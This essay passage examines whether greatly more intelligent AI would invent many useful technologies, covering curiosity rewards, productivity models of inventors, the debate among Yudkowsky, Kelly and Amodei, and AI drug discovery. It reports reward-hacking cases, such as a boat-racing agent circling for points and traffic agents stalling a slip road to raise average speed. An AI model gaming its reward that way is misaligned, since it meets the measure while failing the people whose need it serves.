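An assigned goal may give a system no information about where to start. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. If the only reward in a maze lies 200 correct moves away, an agent that starts by moving at random will almost never reach it, so it has nothing to learn from.

Researchers have tried to solve this since the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding curiosity. In the version by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, which *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) takes as representative, the reward comes from failed predictions. Before each action, the agent predicts what it will observe next. It then acts, compares the result with the prediction, and receives a bonus that grows with the error:

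total reward = task reward + *β* × (prediction error)²

Here *β* sets how much curiosity counts. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the agent predicts that a door leads to position 2, but it leads to position 5. The error is 3, so the bonus is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. The agent then trains its predictor on the result. If it predicts position 4 the next time, the error is 1 and the bonus is only 0.1. Once the agent predicts the door perfectly, the bonus is zero, and the agent does better to try somewhere else.

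*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several alternatives. One compares the agent's predictions with the output of a fixed, randomly generated network. The agent can match that output only in situations like those it has seen. Another rewards the agent for spreading its visits over as many different situations as possible.

Rewarding an agent for prediction errors works badly when something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up random pictures. Each new picture was a surprise, so the agent kept getting rewarded for changing channels, and agents took far longer to learn to reach the goal. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of the error. The agent then gets a reward for things it is learning to predict,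 but none for the television, because it never gets better at predicting the pictures. But the agent has to estimate its own progress, which is difficult when progress is slow or comes in jumps.

Developers now use curiosity in training language models too. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for surprising answers, meaning those to which it had assigned a low probability. Without a limit, the model could collect the bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so the method caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward and reduces its influence as training goes on. If a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and the cap were half the ordinary reward, a surprising correct answer could earn 1.5 and surprising nonsense would still earn nothing.

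That cap prevents the obvious abuse, but it also limits the model's curiosity to the assigned question. The model learns to try unusual ways of reaching an answer that somebody has already decided to reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that agents should investigate instead of just drawing more samples. But even an agent that investigates well may learn useless things, because none of these rewards measures usefulness. An agent can get as much reward for learning the pattern of cracks in a wall as for learning why a battery fails.

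### Agents with nothing to do

Some researchers let agents choose their own tasks. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) receives prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own task in ordinary language. A curiosity reward attaches to single actions, whereas a language model can propose a whole project, such as writing a program to tidy its files, and then plan the steps.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents no task in 18 runs. The agents had a memory that lasted through the run and could respond to their own earlier output, and the human operator interacted with them as little as possible. They kept up coherent activity, including reflection on their own thinking. What they did depended on the model, so it was not just random. None asked for greater capabilities or complained about its tools. The paper attributes these habits to training on human writing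 rather than to self-awareness.

Eighteen runs are too few to say much about any one model, and the models date from 2025. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can stay busy without an assigned task. But an agent that takes its projects from patterns in its training text has no particular reason to pick one that anybody needs. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models and people choose different goals when they direct their own learning, so human curiosity is an uncertain guide to what a model would pursue.

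### Who finds the problem

An optimist would say none of this matters, because people can assign an AI system its goals. Problems with motivation prevent a lot of human invention. Most of the most able people in Stanley's study never patented anything, and many children who could have become inventors apparently never met one. Those who do invent worry about their salaries and their next grant. A company can put 10,000 copies of a model to work on malaria without having to interest them in the problem.

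This seems right about entry and effort, but the people who run the system have their own incentives. If a manager cancels every project that shows no gain within a month, the agents will end up adjusting the recipe in the business district, just as the human players did.

The opposing view is that finding a problem worth solving is a large part of inventing. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students a collection of objects and asked each to arrange some of them and draw the result. Students who handled more objects and kept changing the arrangement made drawings that experts rated as more original, and they tended to be more successful artists years later. The study was small and concerned artists, but there are similar cases in invention. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at the American company 3M, was trying to make a strong glue and produced one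 that barely stuck. It had no obvious use until his colleague Art Fry wanted bookmarks that wouldn't fall out of his hymn book, which led to the Post-it note.

The European survey also supports this view. Inventors rated customers highest as a source of the knowledge behind their inventions, ahead of patents and scientific papers, and rated university and public laboratories lowest. Giuri and Mariani also cite a British project from the 1970s, which found that understanding users' needs was the most important factor in successful innovation. Language models are trained on patents and papers, but much of what customers know about their difficulties has never been written down.

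People who assign problems also tend to choose ones they already know about. Rembrand Koning and colleagues reported in 2021 that biomedical patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams. Only 2.8% of the inventors in the European survey were women. If the same sort of people choose the problems for AI systems, the systems may solve those problems faster but overlook the ones those people haven't noticed.

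How much this limits AI depends on the kind of need. Everyone recognises the need for cheaper batteries and a better malaria vaccine, and one person can assign thousands of such problems, as OpenAI did with open questions in mathematics. Finding the problem is hardly a constraint in these cases, but it matters much more for inventions like the Post-it note, which nobody had asked for. A system could help find such needs by interviewing users or watching them work, but somebody would have to give it access, and it would still need a way to judge which complaints were worth years of effort.

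### The measure and the need

Whoever assigns a problem to a machine usually has to turn a need into a measure of success, and the machine can satisfy that measure without meeting the need. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, crashing and catching fire. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players.

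More capable AI systems can more often earn a high reward without achieving the designer's aim. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different sizes to control cars in a traffic simulation. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the agents were rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller agents helped traffic to merge, but agents above a certain size held cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left the drivers on the slip road waiting.

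A better search can give a worse result when the scoring is flawed. Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to score alloy designs, and a bug gives one design in 10,000 an enormous score although the alloy would crumble. A search of 100 designs has about a 1% chance of including such a design, so it will probably return one that was scored correctly. A search of 100,000 will almost certainly include one and rank it first. The engineer can fix the bug once somebody notices it, but a stronger search may then find another bug that affects fewer designs.

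People do the same when others judge them by a measure. Patents are supposed to mark useful inventions, but the European survey found that about 36% of them were not in use, and about half of those existed to block competitors. A company that rewarded an AI system for patents could expect many more unused patents.

An inventor who personally needs the result is less likely to mistake a high score for success. Carlson wanted copies he could read, so he would not have accepted a blank sheet, however well it scored. An AI system given only the score lacks this check unless the people who assigned the problem keep testing its inventions against the original need, or teach the system to do so.

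## How the ingredients combine

An inventor needs intelligence, imagination, perseverance and motivation together, so the value of extra intelligence depends on whether it can make up for a shortage of the other three. If it can, a far more intelligent system would be far more inventive even with no more imagination, perseverance or motivation than a person has. Otherwise, most of the extra intelligence would not make the system more inventive.

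### Shockley's eight hurdles

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley, the physicist whom Terman's team had rejected as a boy, worked out what happens if the ingredients multiply. He found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. Simpler abilities, such as running speed, vary much less.

The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight hurdles a paper has to clear in Shockley's model. The scientist has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and persist in revising it. Intelligence surely helps with most of these, but the last two depend more on perseverance.

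If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second and so on, the scientist's output is proportional to *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. Someone who is 50% better than average at every hurdle publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸) as someone average at all of them. If output were proportional to the average of the eight abilities instead, the same person would publish only 50% more.

Multiplication also explains why a few people produce most of the work. Suppose that at each hurdle half of all scientists are 50% above average and half are 50% below, and that ability at one hurdle is unrelated to ability at the others. The table shows what 256 such scientists would produce, with average output set at 1.

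| Hurdles the scientist is good at | Number of scientists | Output of each | Share of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 25.6 | 10% |
| 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 27% |
| 6 | 28 | 2.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 56 | 0.95 | 21% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.32 | 9% |
| 3 or fewer | 93 | 0.11 or less | 3% |

The top 37 scientists, about one in seven, produce 68% of the output, although nobody is more than three times as good as anyone else at any one hurdle. The logarithm of output is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output itself should therefore be "log-normal", with most people producing little and a few producing far more. Shockley found roughly this pattern in the laboratories he studied.

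The same arithmetic means that one severe weakness greatly reduces output, since a factor near zero brings the whole product close to zero. The benefit of any one strength is also limited, because the chance of clearing a hurdle can't exceed 100%. A scientist who clears each hurdle half the time can at most double their output by becoming perfect at one of them. If they became perfect at seven of the eight, the last would still stop half of their papers. *Leaky Pipelines*, a web page on processes of this kind, likewise warns that once several stages work well, the rest become a severe bottleneck.

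### Other explanations of the same pattern

In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968), the physicist Clarence Zener also multiplied the factors together but gave each one an upper limit. He assumed that each factor is equally likely to take any value from zero to its maximum. The average of each factor is then half its maximum, so with *n* independent factors the highest possible output is 2^*n* times the average.

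Zener tried this on Shockley's figures for the Los Alamos laboratory, where 161 people had published 258 papers in four years and more than a third had published nothing. Three factors fitted well, giving a maximum of about 13 papers, eight times the average of 1.6. He was pleased with the number three because he had told students for years that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour.

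Zener needed more factors for a larger group. *Statistical Theories of Success* (Zener, 1970) uses data on 6,891 authors listed between 1907 and 1916 in Chemical Abstracts, an index of chemistry papers. The most prolific author had published 149 times the average, excluding each author's first indexed paper. The first power of two above 149 is 2⁸, or 256, so Zener used eight factors. His curve matched the data better than a log-normal curve or the Pareto distribution, which is often used for high incomes and predicts too many extremely prolific authors.

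Zener attributed three of the eight factors to the person, four to workplace conditions such as time and facilities, and one to whether the index covered the author's field. These labels are guesswork, because he chose the number of factors to fit the data and named them afterwards. The number isn't a reliable count of ingredients either, because correlated factors look like fewer independent ones. By his calculation, two perfectly correlated factors look like about 1.6 independent ones.

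A single ability could also produce a skewed pattern. Shockley suggested that a scientist's rate of invention may rise very steeply with the number of ideas they can hold in mind at once. For example, if an invention requires combining three ideas, someone who can hold five has 10 sets of three to consider, while someone who can hold ten has 120. That ability seems much closer to intelligence than to imagination or perseverance, so on this account greater intelligence alone could make someone much more inventive.

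Or early success may lead to later success. An early patent might bring an inventor money, assistants and better projects, which lead to more patents, so small differences in luck grow into large differences in output. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Michlbauer and Zwick (2021), in *Precocious Inventors*, looked for it in the careers of 1,240 German inventors. The quarter who had patented soonest after finishing their education went on to patent about 50% more per year than the others. But they didn't get more research time, larger employers or more co-inventors as their careers went on, and inventors with a very productive start tended to fall back towards the average.

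Michlbauer and Zwick conclude that ability explains the difference better than cumulative advantage does, and the evidence on resources supports them. The decline after a strong start is less informative, because people selected for an unusually good start tend to do less well later anyway, which could hide a modest advantage from early success. Even if lasting differences between people explain most of the skew, the skew doesn't show whether those differences come from one ability or several.

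### Four rules for a thousandfold increase

Multiplication is only one way the ingredients might combine. Suppose invention needs two equally weighted ingredients, intelligence (*x*) and everything else (*y*). Both start at 1, then *x* rises to 1,000 while *y* stays the same. Here *x* is a quantity with a true zero, such as the number of problems solved in a day, rather than an IQ.

| Rule | Formula | Inventive output |
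|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (*x* + *y*) / 2 | about 500 |
| Geometric mean | √(*xy*) | about 32 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*) | about 2 |
| Minimum | the smaller of *x* and *y* | 1 |

In the weighted sum, the ingredients are perfect substitutes. One more unit of intelligence makes up for one unit less of imagination, however little imagination is left, so a brilliant reasoner with no imagination would still invent a great deal.

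Under the geometric mean, doubling one ingredient makes up for halving the other, but if either is missing there is no output. Each further gain in intelligence adds less than the one before if nothing else improves.

The harmonic mean allows much less substitution. It applies when two jobs have to be done one after the other. If an invention takes a day of thinking and a day of testing, someone who thinks 1,000 times as fast finishes in just over one day instead of two. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another minute or so.

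If inventiveness depends on the minimum of the two ingredients, neither can substitute for the other. Extra intelligence is useless without more of the other ingredient, just as extra frames are useless to a bicycle factory that has run out of wheels.

Economists use a formula that covers all four rules and everything between them:

output = ((*x*^ρ + *y*^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily one ingredient replaces the other. The formula gives the weighted sum when ρ is 1 and the harmonic mean when ρ is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, and the minimum as ρ becomes more and more negative. In the example, output is about 266 when ρ is 0.5 and less than 4 when it is −0.5, so a small error in estimating ρ can throw off a forecast of inventions by a factor of 70.

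Shockley's plain product is a more optimistic rule. Under it, a thousandfold rise in one ingredient raises output a thousandfold even if the other stays the same, and raising both tenfold raises output a hundredfold. Under the geometric mean, raising both tenfold raises output only tenfold. With eight equally weighted ingredients, a thousandfold rise in one would raise the geometric mean by a factor of only about 2.4 if the others stayed the same. Even if the ingredients multiply, then, a forecast depends on how much output rises when all of them improve together, and on whether each has an upper limit, as the chance of clearing a hurdle does.

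### Several ingredients in the same inventors

To choose between these rules, researchers would have to measure several ingredients in the same people and count their inventions. A 2013 survey of German inventors comes closest. *Individual Determinants of Inventor Productivity* (Frosch, Harhoff and colleagues, 2015) matched the answers of 1,932 inventors to their patent histories. The inventors worked in clean technology, nanotechnology or machine parts, and 1,312 of them had complete enough records for the main analysis.

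The inventors answered three reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. The inventors also had three minutes to list uses for a brick, and three judges rated how creative each use was. Questionnaires covered personality, attitude to risk and career history.

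To measure output, the researchers counted each inventor's patents that drew more citations per inventor than average for their field and year, then divided that count by the length of the inventor's career. They then added groups of measures to a statistical model one at a time. The table shows how much additional variance each group explained.

| Group of measures | Variance added |
|---|---|
| When the patents were filed, their field and their legal status | 7.7% |
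| Type and size of employer | 2.2% |
| Age | 2.6% |
| Education | 1.9% |
| Puzzles, uses for a brick, attitude to risk, breadth of experience | 0.7% |
| Personality | 1.6% |
| Knowledge gained from other experts | 0.3% |

The whole model explained 17% of the variance. The table shows that adding the last three groups to the usual personal characteristics, age and education, raised the variance explained by personal characteristics from 4.5 to 7.1 percentage points. Frosch and colleagues overstate this increase when they call it a doubling.

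The individual effects were small too. Inventors one standard deviation above average in openness to experience had roughly 17% more of these well-cited patents than the average inventor. Those who scored one standard deviation above average at thinking of creative uses for a brick had about 6% more, and those equally far above average in conscientiousness had about 8% fewer. The conscientiousness result is a little surprising given how much inventors credit perseverance, but the questionnaire measures orderliness and thoroughness as well as persistence. Inventors with a doctorate had nearly 60% more of these patents than those with only vocational training.

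Scores on the reasoning puzzles made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that intelligence doesn't matter, because everyone in the survey had already patented something and the test was far too easy for them. Fifty-eight per cent got all three puzzles right, compared with 48% of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best group in the original research on the test.

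*The Power of Individual-level Drivers of Inventive Performance* (Zwick, Frosch and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of the same survey, did find that cognitive ability was significantly related to inventive performance. It covered more than 1,000 of the inventors. Problem-solving style, education, skills acquired at work, personality and career motivation were also significantly related to performance. "Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and in a sample this large even quite a small effect can be significant.

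According to Frosch, Harhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Clean Technology Innovations in Germany*, survey respondents rated freedom to organise their own work as the strongest motive for taking their first job, with an average of 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. Job security averaged about 3.5.

In the 2015 data, the ingredients were almost unrelated. Puzzle scores had a correlation of 0.10 with the creativity of the uses people suggested for a brick, and −0.04 with openness. This is close to the independence Shockley's model assumes, at least among people who are already inventors.

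### Hints about the rule

The German model adds up the effects of the different measures, so it doesn't test whether they actually combine that way. A proper test would check whether intelligence helps imaginative people more than unimaginative ones. An extra unit of intelligence helps everyone equally under a weighted sum, but under the other three rules it helps people more if they have plenty of the other ingredient.

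One of the report's additional analyses offers indirect evidence on whether the ingredients multiply. It estimated that the effect of openness on output was about ten times as large near the top tenth of inventors as in the middle. Multiplication would produce that pattern, because the same percentage gain is larger in absolute terms for someone who already produces a lot. But open people may also take on riskier projects, which would produce more big successes without any multiplication. And about a quarter of the inventors had no citations, which leaves little room for differences at the lower levels.

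The effect of personality also seems to depend on where an inventor works. In *Put in context*, a study of 1,131 inventors, Wagner, Hoisl and Monroe (2026) found that the link between personality and inventive output varied with the range of technologies in which the inventor's firm held patents. This counts against a model that simply adds personal qualities and working conditions together, each with a fixed weight. It doesn't show that intelligence and imagination interact in the same way.

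Other evidence also counts against perfect substitution. Necessary condition analysis found that children needed a minimum level of intelligence to do well on some creative tasks. Intelligence and perseverance also combine roughly as a product when each attempt has only a small chance of success. The weighted sum, the rule most favourable to a system that improves only in intelligence, therefore looks the least plausible of the four. But the evidence doesn't show which of the other three is right, and their results in the example range from 32 down to 1.

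### Why studies of people can barely settle it

People don't differ enough for the three rules to give clearly different results. Suppose intelligence and one other ingredient both start at 1. If intelligence alone rises by 10%, the weighted sum is 1.050, the geometric mean 1.049 and the harmonic mean 1.048. If it doubles, they are 1.50, 1.41 and 1.33. A study that leaves 83% of the variance unexplained couldn't reliably detect differences like these. The results differ greatly only when intelligence rises much further. At 1,000, they are about 500, 32 and 2.

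The minimum rule predicts no gain in this example because both ingredients start equal, but it can predict an average gain among real people, whose starting amounts differ. Suppose intelligence is the scarcer ingredient for half of them and imagination for the other half. Raising everyone's intelligence by 10% would then raise output by about 10% in the first group and not at all in the second. The average gain would be about 5%, which the other rules also predict. The steady rise in invention with IQ among Finnish men is therefore compatible with all four rules.

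Imprecise tests add to the problem. If two tests each capture 70% of the real differences between people, a measure of how the two abilities work together captures only about half, because it combines the errors of both tests.

IQ has no natural unit, so whether abilities add or multiply can depend on the scale used to measure them. Taking logarithms, for example, turns a product into a sum. A researcher who finds that the effects of intelligence and imagination add together may therefore only have learned something about how the test-makers spaced the scores.

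Teamwork also hides individual weaknesses. Teams of three or four made most of the German inventions. A reader of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* comments that a researcher who is bad at one step of the work can work with someone who is good at it. If an unimaginative engineer has an imaginative partner, the engineer's patents will make it look as though intelligence can replace imagination, when the team had both. Measuring whole teams, or increasing one ingredient in randomly chosen inventors, would be a better test.

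### If intelligence raises the other ingredients

All of this assumes that the other ingredient stays at 1. A more intelligent person or system might also become more imaginative, or more persistent because its attempts succeed more often. The next table shows the same thousandfold increase in intelligence with different amounts of the other ingredient.

| Rule | Other stays at 1 | Other rises to 10 | Other rises to 1,000 |
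|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 500 | 505 | 1,000 |
| Geometric mean | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Minimum | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

A tenfold rise in the other ingredient hardly changes the weighted sum, but it raises output tenfold under the harmonic mean and the minimum. If all the ingredients rise equally, the choice of rule makes no difference. The less the ingredients can replace one another, the more a forecast depends on how much the slowest-growing one rises.

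If better reasoning lets an inventor succeed in ten attempts instead of 100, intelligence has replaced perseverance. The rule for combining them already includes this benefit, so treating it as an increase in perseverance too would count it twice. Intelligence raises perseverance only if the inventor becomes willing or able to make more attempts.

Intelligence and inventiveness seem only loosely connected among people, since scores on most tests of intelligence and divergent thinking are weakly correlated. But these correlations compare different people at one time, so they don't show what would happen if someone's intelligence increased. They also don't apply directly to AI systems, because the same training can improve several abilities at once.

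Training doesn't always improve the ingredients evenly. During 2026 AI models became much better at solving problems, but in a small test the newest ones were no better at telling which of two research proposals experts would prefer. If that test is a fair guide, the weighted sum would still predict many more inventions from that year's progress, while the minimum would predict no increase wherever good judgement about what to try was the ingredient in shortest supply.

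## Whether a far more intelligent system would produce many useful technologies

The rules for combining the ingredients put the gain from a thousandfold rise in intelligence anywhere between nothing and 500-fold, so they can't settle whether a superintelligence would invent a great deal. People who think it would rely on four premises, although they seldom list them:

1. Developers can build a system that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking.
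2. Such a system will have, or can get, everything else that invention takes.
3. Extra intelligence keeps producing extra inventions far above the human level.
4. Many useful technologies are possible that nobody has invented yet.

If all four are true, the system would produce many useful technologies, as long as its goals or its owners pointed it that way.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the first premise part of its definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Good's inference that such a machine could design better machines is valid, but it covers only the designing. He also added the condition, which people often omit when they quote him, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He did not think computers already had every ingredient of invention. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*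 includes his remark that machines were better at routine calculation while "man has the advantage in imagination".

### Returns on intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, took up the third premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks what an AI gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He compares this to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of only 1.0006, yet its output doubled every two minutes.

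In the case he calls a fizzle, improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work yield 6.91 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Adding those units to the original thousand raises the improvement to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the middle case, AI speeds up growth gradually, as one more contributor to a large economy. In the explosive case, each improvement makes a larger one possible.

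Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He also doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold.

That is a reasonable argument about how intelligence can be produced, but we can infer less from it about what that intelligence would invent. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and their descendants invented the transistor with much the same brains. Yudkowsky himself attributes most of the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries to time, by which he means a long chain of discoveries that each depended on earlier ones. He expects computers to get through such chains much faster.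 A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about a billion operations a second. That speed helps with the steps in the chain that consist of thinking, but many others consist of building something and seeing what happens.

### Whether imagination comes with intelligence

One reply to the worry that invention takes more than intelligence is that imagination and perseverance also come from the brain, so a system that thinks better will have more of them. Yudkowsky builds this into his definition of intelligence, which is roughly the ability to efficiently find the rare options that achieve a goal, in many fields. A system that never considered unusual options would not be very intelligent by that definition, however well it reasoned.

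A drawback of the definition is that the word "intelligence" may add nothing to an explanation. *The Futility of Intelligence*, an online essay, suggests deleting the word from any sentence that uses it to explain something. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" then becomes "The AI will invent nanotechnology", which makes the same prediction. A commenter replies that "the cheetah won because it was fast" is a real explanation, since it rules out a head start. The commenter adds that a dog or a five-year-old would make a terrible general however much training they had.

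The commenter is right that a large enough gap in ability matters in almost every field. But if intelligence means whatever it takes to reach goals, nobody can tell how much of it a system has from its proofs or test scores. If intelligence instead means reasoning, learning and solving problems, whether imagination comes with it is a factual question, and the evidence so far is mixed. AI models have proved theorems using approaches that specialists had missed, but they haven't become noticeably better at choosing promising research.

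The other reply is that developers can make up for a single system's lack of perseverance by running more copies for longer. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* points out that the same chips can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

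A million such copies working around the clock would do as many hours of thinking as 42 to 420 million people working 40-hour weeks, which is roughly four to 40 times the world's ten million or so researchers. That would be an enormous increase, though well short of a thousandfold, and copies that think alike would add less than that.

### Kelly's two objections

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His essay on The Technium makes two separate objections to it. The first is that solving problems also requires imagination, perseverance and intuition, which he expects people to supply. The second is that it requires data and experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

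The first objection has become weaker in mathematics, where models have changed approach when the old one failed and teams of agents have kept working for weeks. Kelly had already partly conceded it in an earlier essay, The Technium's *Thinkism*, which expects a superhuman AI to ask questions that no human would. The objection still holds in part, because somebody has to judge which untested idea deserves years of work and know about needs that nobody has written down.

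The second objection still stands, because even a system with unlimited imagination would have to wait for a mouse to age. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything published about them, and that physicists 1,000 times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation of a cell can run fast, but somebody has to check its results against a real cell, which changes at its own pace.

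He aims this argument at people who expected a superintelligence to transform the world within days, and it succeeds against their view. He accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps significantly, so his argument is compatible with a great many inventions over 20 years, which would be enough to make the claim about many useful technologies true.

### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that having to run experiments will hold a fast thinker back, but they argue that a scientist can sometimes make an experiment unnecessary by reasoning. They discuss this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

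Better reasoning may show that old data already contain the answer, suggest a quicker test, or make sense of many experiments run at once. An engineer who can't decide between two theories can build a device that works under either. Engineers already think more when tests are expensive, as with space probes, than when they are cheap, as with software.

Their main example is Einstein. They say his general theory of relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until the eclipse photographs of 1919, although it already explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. Eight years is right only if you count from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for how far the sun bends starlight. That figure was half the correct one. He found the error by reasoning and doubled the figure in 1915, when he completed the theory, before anyone had measured the effect.

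This refutes the claim that thinking about old data never yields new knowledge. But general relativity is a short set of equations about a few quantities, whereas a living cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules that affect one another. Thought can probably replace more of the experiments in problems that resemble general relativity than in problems that resemble a cell.

Yudkowsky also argues that researchers must be in shorter supply than instruments, because most laboratories close at night. In particle physics and astronomy, where instruments are scarcer, nobody would leave one idle. But this argument supports only a modest gain, because a laboratory that works eight hours a day can at most triple its hours before it needs more equipment.

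Protein folding is a test of both sides' views. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one protein's shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that if an AI could work out these shapes by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would probably follow very soon. Kelly had mocked a similar scenario, in which an AI solves protein folding in hours, orders proteins by post and has nanotechnology within days.

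Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes in 2020, and by 2022 the company had released more than 200 million predicted structures, far more than laboratories could have produced. AlphaFold could replace so many experiments because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had spent five decades working out in the laboratory. Six years after the 2020 result, nobody has molecular nanotechnology, so knowing proteins' shapes was evidently not the last obstacle. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he meant a general superintelligence that would go on to design the machines.

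### Where biology loses its time

Amodei thinks people should ask how much more output an extra unit of intelligence brings, as economists do for labour and capital. He lists five things that could limit the gain: the slowness of the physical world, a lack of data, chaotic systems that are hard to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligent systems to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells to replace one on animals.

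He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. The same small group of people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and the discoveries often could have been made much earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial immune system. By his account, biologists had known about the immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes.

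The history is less favourable to him than that. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA and did not know what they were for. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. To make that comparison they needed databases of viral DNA, which barely existed in 1987. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 researchers showed how to aim it at a chosen sequence. British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in November 2023.

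Better reasoning might have saved much of the seven years between 2005 and 2012. It would probably have saved less of the 18 years before that, when the data were missing, or of the 11 years after, which went mostly to development and trials. Amodei makes a stronger argument when he says that most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

As chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei has an interest in high estimates, but critics have also called his estimate too low. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay, quotes his footnote on the "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". One participant objects that he gives no reason why AI should stop near the level of the best humans.

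### A drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years. In 2019 the company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to search biological data and publications for proteins that might drive the scarring, and settled on an enzyme called TNIK. A second system proposed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 and had a candidate drug by February 2021, about 18 months after the start. This stage usually takes several years and involves testing many more molecules.

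The first safety trials in people began in late 2021 and early 2022. A phase 2 trial, which looks for signs that a drug works, then enrolled 71 patients at more than 20 Chinese hospitals. Insilico and its collaborators published the results in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the difference could be due to chance. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

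The drug still needed a larger and longer trial. Nerandomilast, a rival drug for the same disease, took nearly three and a half years to go from published phase 2 results to American approval in October 2025. On that schedule, rentosertib would go on sale in late 2028, about nine years after the project began. An AI that had designed it instantly would have brought the sale date forward by 18 months.

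Kelly's point about calendar time therefore holds for this drug, but greater intelligence could still raise the share of drugs that succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better designs raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same trials would yield five times as many drugs without any trial running faster. Waiting also delays each drug but doesn't limit how many can be tested at once, which depends on money, hospitals and willing patients.

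The evidence that AI makes it more likely that drugs will succeed in trials is promising only for phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI passed phase 1, clearly above the industry average. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, much like other drugs, though only a few had got that far. DSP-1181, an early example, entered trials in 2020 after less than a year of design work, and its developers dropped it after phase 1.

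That pattern makes sense because a chemist can use data on other molecules to predict many of the properties that make a molecule safe, but whether blocking a given enzyme helps a sick person depends on human biology that nobody has measured well. The AI systems were also narrow tools, so these results don't show what a system with a far better grasp of disease could do.

### Forty-one new materials

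In November 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, seemed to show how fast research can go without people. It tried to make 58 compounds that computers had predicted would be stable and that nobody was known to have made. AI chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software analysed the results with X-rays. When a recipe failed, the system tried another. The team reported that the lab had made 41 of the compounds in 17 days.

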